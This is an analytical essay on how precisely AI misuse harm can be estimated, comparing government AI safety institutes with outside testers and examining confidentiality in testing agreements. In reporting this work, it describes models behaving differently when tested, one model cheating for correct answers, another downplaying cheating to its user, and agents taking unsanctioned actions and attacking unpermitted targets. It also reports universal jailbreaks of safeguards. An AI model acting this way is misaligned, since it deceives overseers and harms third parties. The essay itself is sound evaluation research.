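In an illustrative example, an estimator's median guesses for one kind of attack on companies are 20 attempts a year (N), a 5% chance of success without AI (p), a model that doubles that chance (G = 1), safeguards that let through a fifth of the model's help (L = 0.2) and $50 million of harm per success (H). The extra harm is 20 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million a year.

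Each guess could be wrong by a multiple, so it makes sense to measure uncertainty in powers of ten. A spread (standard deviation) of 0.5 means the true value is within a factor of about 3 of the median two-thirds of the time, and a spread of 0.2 means it is within a factor of about 1.6 equally often. Suppose N, G and H each have a spread of 0.5, p and L each have a spread of 0.4, and the five errors are independent and lognormal, so an overestimate by any multiple is as likely as an underestimate by the same multiple.

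When independent factors multiply, the squares of their spreads add up:

0.5² + 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.5² = 1.07

The total has a spread of √1.07, or about 1.03. A 90% range extends 1.645 spreads on either side of the median, and 10 to the power of 1.645 × 1.03 is about 50. The true harm therefore lies somewhere between a fiftieth of $10 million and 50 times that amount. Better information shrinks the range as follows:

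| What the estimator has | Spread of G, L and N | Median times or divided by | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 50 | $0.2 million to $500 million |
| Access to the model and its safeguards | 0.2, 0.15, 0.5 | 25 | $0.4 million to $250 million |
| Perfect knowledge of G and L | 0, 0, 0.5 | 22 | $0.5 million to $220 million |
| Access, plus intelligence on attackers | 0.2, 0.15, 0.25 | 16 | $0.6 million to $160 million |

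Access usefully halves the range in each direction, but the top figure is still more than 600 times the bottom one. G and L contribute only 0.41 of the 1.07, so the other three factors keep the range wide even when the estimator knows G and L exactly. Good tests already provide most of the improvement that perfect tests could. After that, an hour with someone who knows how many gangs are active would improve this estimate more than another month of testing the model.

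The range is wider than the one SaferAI found for ransomware against small companies, where the high end was about 200 times the low end. Ransomware is a common crime with a long record, and SaferAI left L out. The independence assumption also makes the range too narrow. If a more helpful model draws in more attackers, N and G rise together, and a correlation of 0.5 between them would raise the factor of 50 to about 78.

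Access changes the central estimate as well as the width of the range. With these spreads, it would shift that estimate by more than a factor of four about one time in three. The $10 million could become $2.5 million or $40 million, and a government might act differently on those two figures even though both have wide ranges.

Access helps most when the estimator is comparing models. Suppose an official has to decide which of two new models needs stricter controls. The same attackers would use either model against the same victims, so N, p and H cancel out, and the ratio between the two harms depends only on each model's G and L. With public data, the 90% range for that ratio runs from the median divided by about 31 to the median multiplied by about 31. Access reduces that factor to about 4, provided that the errors for the two models are unrelated. Similarly, when a developer wants to know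 whether new safeguards have reduced the harm from an existing model, only L matters, because the other terms haven't changed.

The type of misuse also affects the value of access. For a common type of fraud, police and bank records might reduce the spreads of N, p and H to 0.2 each, and access would then cut the factor from about 16 to 5. For a biological attack, the spread of N might be 1 or more, so access would cut the factor only from about 170 to 100.

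### Precise but wrong

This arithmetic assumes that the testers' errors are as likely to be high as low. But several common faults push a measurement of G in one direction, and the testers may not notice. A cap on computing or a short access period cuts off the longest tasks. An early version of the model may use tools badly. A model that recognises a test may hold back or behave more cautiously than it would with a customer, and this is hard to detect without reading its reasoning.

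Suppose the true G is 1, but a capped test puts it at 0.3 with a spread of 0.2. The testers' 90% range would be 0.14 to 0.64, which excludes the true value. An outsider who guessed 1 with a spread of 0.5 would have a range of 0.15 to 6.6, which is wide but includes it. The testers' mistake is hard to see in the total, because $3 million times or divided by 25 still includes $10 million. It would do much more damage in a comparison of two models, where the whole advantage is the precision of G and L.

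Cheating can inflate a model's score. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests of a Chinese model by Irregular, a private lab that evaluates AI models' hacking ability. GLM-5.3 completed multistage attacks in one evaluation and broke its instructions in another. A tester who counted only correct answers would have credited it with skill it hadn't shown. Outsiders can catch this as well as an institute can, by reading the transcripts.

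### Forecasting the next model

Estimating next year's harm requires guessing about next year's models. UK AISI has seen more unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies, so its record is a reasonable test of whether access improves those guesses.

The institute measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. To work out how long an expert would need for each hacking task, staff timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. They then gave each model up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task and fitted a curve to the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon, for example, was 16 minutes.

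In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and UK AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The later estimate was not obviously careless. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and the non-profit METR's data on software tasks gave 4.2 months. But agreement among past data can't show that the next model will follow the same curve.

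The test also had too few hard tasks. Only six were eight hours or longer, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the token limit, so the institute could no longer determine the model's time horizon. The institute needed harder tasks and more experts to time on them, which early access to the model didn't provide.

Outsiders working on the same question did about as well. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested its tasks with ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The more recent figure falls between the institute's two estimates and is closer to the later one, 4.7 months. The one-month gap doesn't mean much, because the studies used different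 tasks and Lyptus used a 50% success rate instead of 80%.

Confidential access did let UK AISI measure the jump sooner. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, so an outsider who relied on public models couldn't have measured the jump when it happened. UK AISI could tell ministers and the NCSC that the old trend had broken while most attackers still couldn't use the model. That early warning may be more useful to a government than a more accurate trend estimate.

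UK AISI said that its curve was not a forecast, so it would be unfair to score it as a failed one. But anyone who estimates future harm has to extrapolate, and the institute's experience suggests that early access to models doesn't make extrapolation much more reliable.

### How much computing to allow

UK AISI's fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens made its results comparable over time but made every model look weaker. By March 2026 UK AISI had found that success rates rose by about the same amount each time it doubled the token budget. In July it published a much larger set of experiments in *More compute, more capability*. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarised this work for regulators as a warning about low-budget evaluations.

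The researchers tested models at a range of token limits. About 8% of the hacking tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. For frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. The trend that the institute had revised in February therefore depended partly on the token limit its own staff had chosen.

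The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones most like a real intrusion. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network that would take an expert 20 hours, until the institute allowed at least 30 million tokens.

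Extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an exploit works. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual computing budget. Extra computing may therefore help less with biology questions than with hacking, since a model can't run a laboratory experiment to check its advice.

An estimate of G should use the token budget an attacker would pay for. UK AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, a run at the old 2.5-million-token limit cost about $2. An amateur might stop there, but a ransomware crew hoping for a six-figure payment would not. Any single figure for G therefore depends on an assumption about the attacker's budget, so an estimator needs a separate value for each type of attacker.

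The seven-fold change in the horizon was far bigger than the error the worked example allows for, because a spread of 0.2 in G implies that a tester will hardly ever be wrong by more than a factor of three. Nobody has shown that G rises in proportion to the time horizon, and it probably rises less. Even so, an institute that had tested only at 2.5 million tokens would have been far too confident in its result.

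The remedy is expensive but not secret. UK AISI now tests at several budgets, looks for the point where performance stops rising, and is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. Outsiders with enough money can do the same with any released model, unless its safeguards interfere with the tests.

### When everyone has the same model

Open-weight models allow a fairer comparison of institutes and outsiders because anyone can download the weights and test them. If the institutes' results still differ from the outsiders', the cause must be method, money or skill.

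#### GLM-5.2

Both institutes tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached the same conclusion for short tasks, but found that on longer tests in simulated networks GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

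Irregular, a private lab, got almost the same answer. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) places the model in a similar range to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but finds it less reliable. The model often got through the early steps of Irregular's multistage scenarios but solved none of them. Three testers using different tasks thus agreed on the model's overall level. UK AISI and Irregular, the two that tested long attacks, also agreed that its weakness was sustaining them.

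In outside tests, two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI instead measured how far a model could get in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, so both results can be true. A public-data model that relied only on the companies' results would probably put G too high for attacks that need an exploit.

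#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The largest disagreement was between an institute and a developer. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI put it about eight months behind, on tests covering hacking, programming, science, reasoning and mathematics. UK AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks alone.

CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any results. Two of the tests weren't public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained the model on them. A developer can choose to publish the benchmarks that suit its model, which can bias the risk models that outside researchers build from developers' reports. The researchers can correct for this by writing their own private tests, which takes money and expertise but no confidential access.

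#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so the institutes had a result before most outsiders could run the model. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 Chrome tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

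The institutes could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall score for it came from one set of 41 tasks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 give an idea of how noisy such a score is, since GLM-5.2 got 21% on the Chrome tests in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment.

Outsiders later ranked Kimi K3 much higher on a different kind of work, cyber threat intelligence, which is mostly done by defenders. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg and Gottumukkala (2026) found that when models had enough turns, Kimi K3 shared the top of the ranking with the closed model Grok 4.6 and a smaller relative of GLM-5.3. At the benchmark's published limit of 70 messages, they couldn't distinguish the leading open models' performance from that of the closed ones. The smaller GLM model cost $2 a run, against $28 for Grok 4.6 and $50 for Claude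 Opus 5.

The paper presents the dependence on budget as a finding in its own right. Two people without privileged access had found much the same problem as UK AISI.

#### Closed models still get in the way

Measuring how far behind an open model is also requires measuring the closed model in front, and the institutes do have an advantage there. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' system-level safeguards switched off. SaferAI had no such arrangement. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of SaferAI's hacking tasks that the team couldn't finish the benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none. An outsider who counted refusals as failures would conclude that the open model was more capable.

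The institutes' own figures for the open models are probably a little low. UK AISI didn't try to tune its set-up to them, and CAISI didn't test versions with the refusals removed, which an attacker could make by editing the weights.

The safeguards on these models have large gaps even before anyone removes them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but none of ten exploit-building tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, reports that Z.ai's next model was no better protected, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. An estimator can put L close to 1 for such a model without seeing the developer's private records.

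That changes the worked example. If L is known to be 1 and an outsider can measure G with a spread of 0.2, the 90% range runs from the median divided by about 24 to the median multiplied by about 24. For an institute with good access to a closed model, the factor is about 25. So outsiders are not at much of a disadvantage when they estimate the harm from open models, and attackers were using cheap open models, among other tools, in the autumn of 2026.

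GLM-5.3 also offers a rough check on the institute's work. In July UK AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, while warning that they might not match the recent jump by Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and about five months later, in late September, Fasano and colleagues described GLM-5.3 as similarly strong at building complete exploits on its own. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a cheaper rival, but CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

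### Laboratory trials

In biology, the best public evidence on uplift comes from outside the institutes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes in detail Active Site's trial with 153 novices, which found no overall benefit from AI. UK AISI, by contrast, has released only part of its laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues counted who finished all the core tasks and also compared the groups on individual tasks. The AI group did better on four out of five, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

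A likelihood ratio of 1.4 corresponds to a G of 0.4 in the formula. The range runs from slightly below zero, meaning a small hindrance, to about 1.6, so even the largest public trial of its kind leaves open whether mid-2025 models helped novices a lot or not at all. The UK institute's protocol study gave a much clearer result, but on the easier half of the problem.

More volunteers would narrow the range. A trial would need about 430 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10% by the usual statistical standard. The volunteers would need laboratory space and supervision for weeks, which a government or a foundation could pay for.

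Pre-deployment access helps less here than it does for hacking, because the developer may release the model before the volunteers have finished. The novices' trial used models from mid-2025, and its results came out in February 2026, when better models were available. An institute could start earlier than an outsider, but the model would be old by the time either finished.

If UK AISI's unreleased laboratory results are more precise than the public trial, the institute has a better estimate of G for biology than anyone outside the companies. It may not if those results come from a few dozen volunteers. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and nobody has published a comparison of the unreleased results with the trial.

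### Forecasters with secret information

The closest test of whether secret information improves forecasts comes from American intelligence agencies. In the early 2010s, they ran an internal prediction market where analysts with security clearances traded on the probability of world events. At the same time, the agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran a public forecasting tournament with many of the same questions. The Good Judgment Project won the tournament with volunteers, recruited by academics, who worked from newspapers and other public sources.

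In *Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market*, Goldstein and colleagues (2015) compared the analysts' market with the Good Judgment Project. They used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The project's best method scored roughly 30% better than the analysts' market. People often cite this as proof that amateurs using public information forecast better than professionals with access to secrets.

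Leech and Yagudin (2022) objected in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* that much of the gap came from how each side combined its forecasts. The project polled its forecasters, gave more weight to those with good records and then pushed the average away from 50%, because people who agree may each hold a different piece of the evidence. Squaring the odds, for example, turns an average of 70% into 84%. The analysts had only a prediction market, and not many of them traded in it. When Leech and Yagudin compared the two sides' prediction markets, the volunteers' market did about as well as the analysts'.

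On this reading, amateurs didn't outperform the analysts, but the analysts' secret information gave them no visible advantage. The quality of the method mattered more than access to secret information. An institute could lose the benefit of its access in the same way if it collected its staff's estimates badly.

There are good reasons not to apply the result directly to AI misuse. The tournament needed questions whose answers everyone could check, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. Newspapers cover such questions well, and secret information may help least on them. But before a new model is released, newspaper readers have no way to learn its success rate without safeguards. The comparison is more relevant to N, where an institute's advantage would come from the same kind of intelligence reporting that the analysts had.

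### No one has kept score

Nobody appears to have published a scored comparison of insiders' and outsiders' estimates of AI misuse risk. The institutes haven't published any risk estimates to score. Outsiders' forecasts of AI capability and of trial results have been both too high and too low, but no government tester has publicly forecast the same questions.

Scoring the estimates themselves would take years. Under the worked example's assumptions, an insider with access would need an average of about 15 separate outcomes to show, at odds of 20 to 1, that the narrower estimates were better. There will hopefully never be that many large epidemics or attacks on power grids. Even for ransomware, analysts can observe only total losses, so to find the extra harm from one model they have to estimate what the losses would have been without it.

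Comparing forecasts of intermediate quantities would be quicker. Before the results were in, UK AISI's staff and a group of outside forecasters could each predict how many novices would finish a laboratory trial, when an open model would first beat Zero Energy, or how many ransomware incidents the NCSC would handle in the next six months. Giving a random half of the outsiders the institute's unpublished test results would show how much the information improves forecasts, separately from the skill of the people who normally hold it. The developers whose models were tested would first have to agree.

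## What do agreements with developers keep the institutes from publishing?

Outsiders don't know the exact terms, because neither institute is known to have published a testing agreement with a developer and no copy seems to have leaked. The terms allow some criticism, since UK AISI has named OpenAI and Anthropic models in unflattering reports. But it reports only some of its tests, and much of what outsiders know about its attacks on safeguards comes from the developers' own documents. A model that neither institute has written about may be well protected, badly protected or untested.

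### What is known about the terms

Official documents describe principles but don't give the clauses of the agreements. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised "publicly accountable evaluations" and said the institute would share its findings with the public, companies and other governments where appropriate. It also said that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what AI companies tell each other, so the institute could act as a trusted intermediary. That role requires some secrecy, because it works only if each company trusts the institute not to pass its secrets to rivals.

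The institute gave more detail in February 2024, which Buckley (2024) summarised in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* for techUK, the British technology trade association. The institute would keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. It would publish selected results, without promising a report on every test, and leave out anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security.

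That October AISI described its internal rules. Staff give each company and each pre-release test its own code name, and only people on a named list can see a project's material. The institute also wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests, presumably because a company that had the questions could train a model on them. It was still deciding how much to tell companies so that they would trust its results without learning its whole method.

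Before testing a model, the institute's staff write and approve a draft report and plans for the experiments, including the kinds of headline claim they expect to make. This "preregistration" should make it harder for staff to quietly drop an awkward test. But the institute isn't known to publish the plans, so outsiders can't compare what it meant to report with what it reported.

It is not publicly known whether a developer sees a draft, whether it can insist on cuts, or how long the institute must wait before publishing. The British memoranda leave confidentiality to separate agreements. Anthropic received the 2024 findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks before the public did. In August 2026 OpenAI responded to one of the institute's reports on the day it came out, so it presumably knew the report was coming. Neither fact shows that a developer can change the text.

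The US government is no more open. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that prominent organisations on the left and right had written to ask for it.

### "No running commentary"

The British government says its practice is not to disclose which models the institute tests. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. According to Hansard, Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 14 January that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on tests or access because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

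He answered the same way on 10 February, when an MP asked whether the institute had assessed xAI's Grok before its launch. According to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026), he said the institute regularly tests models "across leading labs" and works with them to fix vulnerabilities. This doesn't confirm that anyone tested Grok, though it is easy to read as a yes. xAI has no announced collaboration with the British institute.

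Before a launch, there is a fair commercial reason not to confirm a test, because doing so would reveal to competitors that a new model exists and is nearly ready. That reason is much weaker after release, when silence mainly protects a company that refused access. The January question was about models that the companies had already released.

Refusing to comment also works only if officials do it every time. If they confirm the tests that reflect well on them, people will start to hear "no comment" as "no". The government hasn't been consistent. In July Narayan himself named three companies whose core models the institute sees early, as eWeek reported. When Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model the week before.

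### What the law protects without a contract

Even without an agreement, the law would protect some of what developers share. It protects information from a company much better than it protects the institute's own measurements.

In Britain, anyone can ask a public body for information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Act applies to it. Two exemptions matter most here:

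- **Section 41** covers information that the body obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. Officials don't apply the Act's usual public-interest test, but a court deciding a claim for breach of confidence would consider the public interest anyway.
- **Section 43** covers trade secrets, and any information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. The body must still release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

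The exemptions allow a body to refuse a request but don't forbid it to publish. Any prohibition comes from a contract or from the common-law duty of confidence, which can bind people who receive information knowing it is secret, even if they signed nothing. A developer could ask a court to stop a publication that would break this duty.

When the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, answered a request about an AI project, it said that it starts from a presumption of disclosure (ONR, 2026). It still withheld cost breakdowns, funding proposals and its arrangements with partners, on the grounds that these would show competitors the partners' pricing and AI capabilities. The case didn't involve testing a frontier model, but a request for the text of a testing agreement would probably raise similar arguments.

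American law protects companies more strongly. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from a person or company. For 45 years, when companies had been required to supply information, most courts let agencies withhold it only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or would make such information harder for the government to get.

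The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private, but didn't decide whether that promise is always necessary. A developer can easily meet this standard for an unreleased model or a list of weaknesses in its safeguards, and doesn't have to show that publication would harm it competitively.

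Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority must lose their job and can go to prison for up to a year. The Act covers what officials learn through an official examination as well as documents that a company sends in. Employees of the US centre therefore have a personal reason to be cautious, beyond protecting the centre's relationship with the developer.

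Cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which federal laboratories sign with companies, have even stricter rules. The laboratory must protect the company's confidential information, and it can also agree to keep commercially valuable results of the joint work secret for up to five years, longer than the commercial life of any AI model so far. NIST used CRADAs for the AI safety consortium it set up in 2024. It called that year's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they weren't CRADAs.

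| Rule | Information from the developer | The institute's own test results |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 41 | Protected | Generally not covered, unless they reveal what the developer supplied |
| UK, section 43 | Protected if release would be likely to do commercial harm | Possibly covered, subject to the public interest |
| US, Exemption 4 | Protected | Generally not covered, unless they reveal what the developer supplied |
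| US, Trade Secrets Act | Disclosure can be a crime | Possibly covered, if they reveal a company's confidential business information |
| US, CRADA rules, if they apply | Protected | Can stay secret for up to five years |

The law seems to let UK AISI publish many of its own scores. If the institute withholds them, the reason is more likely to be a contract, a security concern or a wish to get access to the developer's next model. What the institute can publish about safeguards is less clear, because it tests them with inside information from the developer. It could report that a jailbreak took six hours without revealing much of that information, but explaining how the jailbreak worked would reveal a lot.

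### Developers as publishers

The simplest way for an institute's finding to reach the public is for the developer to publish it in the model's system card, because a developer can disclose its own secrets without breaching confidentiality.

In 2025 the developers did this in blog posts. One flaw made Anthropic restructure its safeguards, and the trade publication CyberScoop reported that the company also concluded from it that deeper access could help government testers find more sophisticated flaws. AISI published a post the same day welcoming the two companies' accounts.

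The 2026 cards contain harsher findings. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model's protections against hacking. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work and succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final set-up because of a fault in the version OpenAI gave it. The Maynard–Narayan exchange about GPT-5.5 in July was therefore about something OpenAI had already published.

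OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) includes findings that reflect poorly on the company's own safeguards. It reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing, often within hours, and that these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, but adds that the institute "expects further red teaming to surface similar jailbreaks".

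But OpenAI decided where to put UK AISI's finding, which appears on page 77 of the card. The card opens with the six "most important things to know", including the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. A reader who stopped at that summary would estimate a much lower L than one who reached page 77.

The account also lacks detail. OpenAI mentions "several rounds" without saying how many, and "often" within hours without giving a time for each. The card doesn't show whether the last round took longer than the first, which an estimator would most want to know about L. OpenAI says the card's section on safeguards is the public version of an internal report that also contains details useful to attackers.

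System cards can also reveal the terms of access. The GPT-5.6 card mentions, as a caveat about comparisons between models, that UK AISI could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full chain of thought but not those of the older models. Neither company's 2025 list of what it shared had included full chains of thought. The institute found that the model sometimes described its own approach as cheating in its chain of thought but played this down to the user. Testers might otherwise have missed the difference.

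The institute has written about these models too, though mostly about other things:

| Model | In the institute's own posts | In OpenAI's system card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Its hacking ability, including an attack on a whole simulated network | The institute beat the cyber safeguards in six hours and couldn't check the final version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Two unsanctioned actions in a test in July; failure on Zero Energy | The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round |
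| GPT-6 Astra | More unsanctioned attacks in simulations than GPT-5.6 Sol; success on Zero Energy | The model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope |

The GPT-5.6 row is the most revealing, because none of the titles in AISI's index of posts, which runs to late October 2026, mentions the model's safeguards. A reader who relied on the index would have learned about the model's capabilities and conduct but could easily have missed that AISI had bypassed the safeguards in every attempt.

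### Two unflattering reports

UK AISI has also published bad news itself. On 4 August 2026, a week after discovering the problem, it disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a hacking test. Models acting on their own initiative are a different problem from misuse, but the episode shows that the institute can publish unfavourable findings about named products. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the disclosure alongside similar findings from a private testing firm.

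AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) names Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and gives the number of runs for each, which allows a comparison that neither company would have volunteered. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or about 3%. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The institute's post doesn't name those five, so their developers got no credit.

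The institute was also frank about its own mistakes. It had left internet access on, lacked a system for watching the test as it ran, and misconfigured some tasks so that they appeared to the agents to have no permitted solution. It stressed that it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and that the public couldn't buy the models in that form. Both companies would have wanted that caveat, but it is true and relevant. The institute's openness had limits, since it declined to be interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

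The incident is a weaker test of how freely the institute can publish than it looks, because keeping it quiet would have been difficult whatever the agreements required. One agent had proposed malicious code in public on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and a volunteer there had caught it. The institute also had to tell GitHub and the people affected.

The second case is better evidence, because outsiders could not have discovered the result themselves. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the institute tested in simulations whether the model would attack targets it had no permission to touch. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported on 28 September that Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives the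 rate. The institute thus published a result suggesting that a new flagship product was worse in one respect than the model it replaced.

By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be right, because OpenAI measured ordinary work while the institute set up hacking exercises with the filters off. But someone who read only OpenAI's results would rank the two models in the opposite order from someone who read only the institute's.

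On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting. The institute published its post 19 days later. The institute's result may have reached the public earlier, since the crypto news site Forkast mentions it in an article that also discusses the system card.

It is unclear whether publishing the incident report hurt the institute. On the day of the report, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing and concentrate on higher-risk evaluations, according to CyberScoop. That is a sensible response to a security failure, but it could also leave testers with less freedom. Four weeks after the report, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The timing makes retaliation look possible, but the Trump administration's reported request that developers not share models with Britain is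 at least as good an explanation. If the institute doesn't know the reason, it may still be more careful about publishing next time.

### What silence means

The record gives several reasons why the British institute might not have reported a serious problem it found in a model.

An institute may have published no result under a model's name because it didn't test the model, as apparently happened with Mythos 5.1. The result may also be delayed. For example, AISI didn't publish its February 2026 estimate of the growth in hacking ability until May. The developer may have published the finding in its system card instead, or the institute may have published it without naming the model. In an early set of results, AISI called the models by colours, such as Red and Purple, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. Similarly, the passage of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* where AISI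 reports the 40-fold gap in jailbreaking effort doesn't identify either model, so nobody can use the figure to choose between products.

The effect on a careful reader's beliefs can be worked out. Suppose that 30% of new models have weak safeguards, meaning that a skilled team could beat them within a day. A month after a launch, the institute has published nothing. The chance that the model's safeguards are weak now depends on what the institute usually does:

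| The institute's practice | Chance that the safeguards are weak, given silence |
|---|---|
| Tests every model, catches every weak one and always reports it | 0% |
| Tests 80% of models, catches 90% of the weak ones it tests, and reports 40% of those it catches | 23% |
| The same, but also reports 60% of the strong safeguards it tests | 37% |

In the second row, the chance that a weak model leads to a report is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 29%. The other 71% of weak models produce silence, as do all the strong ones, so silence lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is weak only from 30% to 23%. In the third row, good results are published more readily than bad ones, so silence raises that estimate. The percentages are invented, because nobody outside the institute knows the real ones. A reader who treats silence as reassurance is assuming something close to the first row.

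The institute publishes unevenly across companies. As of late October 2026, the titles and summaries in its index named nine closed models, all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. They also named three Chinese models with public weights, which the institute could test without a confidential agreement. They named no Gemini model, although Google DeepMind has worked with the institute for years and the MP who asked a question in January assumed the institute had early access to Gemini 3. The institute has tested more than 30 models. Longer reports may mention others, but most people will see only the titles and summaries.

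Developers that give testers access and let them publish the results get most of the bad publicity. A customer comparing public records would find a list of successful jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 and little for Gemini. That difference may reflect only what the companies and the institute chose to publish, but it gives developers a reason to keep test results private.

Selective publication can raise estimates of misuse risk as well as lower them. Record-breaking results make better reports than failures do, so published measurements of G probably come disproportionately from tests where a model did something new. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy was published as a comparison for two successes. Published capability results also tend to come from models with their protections switched off, as AISI notes in the abstract of its Zero Energy paper.

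Risk models built on public data have the same gap. SaferAI assumes that L is 1, which gives an upper limit. Taking an empty record to mean sound safeguards would in effect set L at 0, making the extra harm zero however capable the AI model was. The AI model in the first section would add $5 million a year in harm without safeguards, so the estimate could be anywhere from nothing to $5 million, and the institute's silence does little to narrow that range.

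## What do governments withhold for their own reasons?

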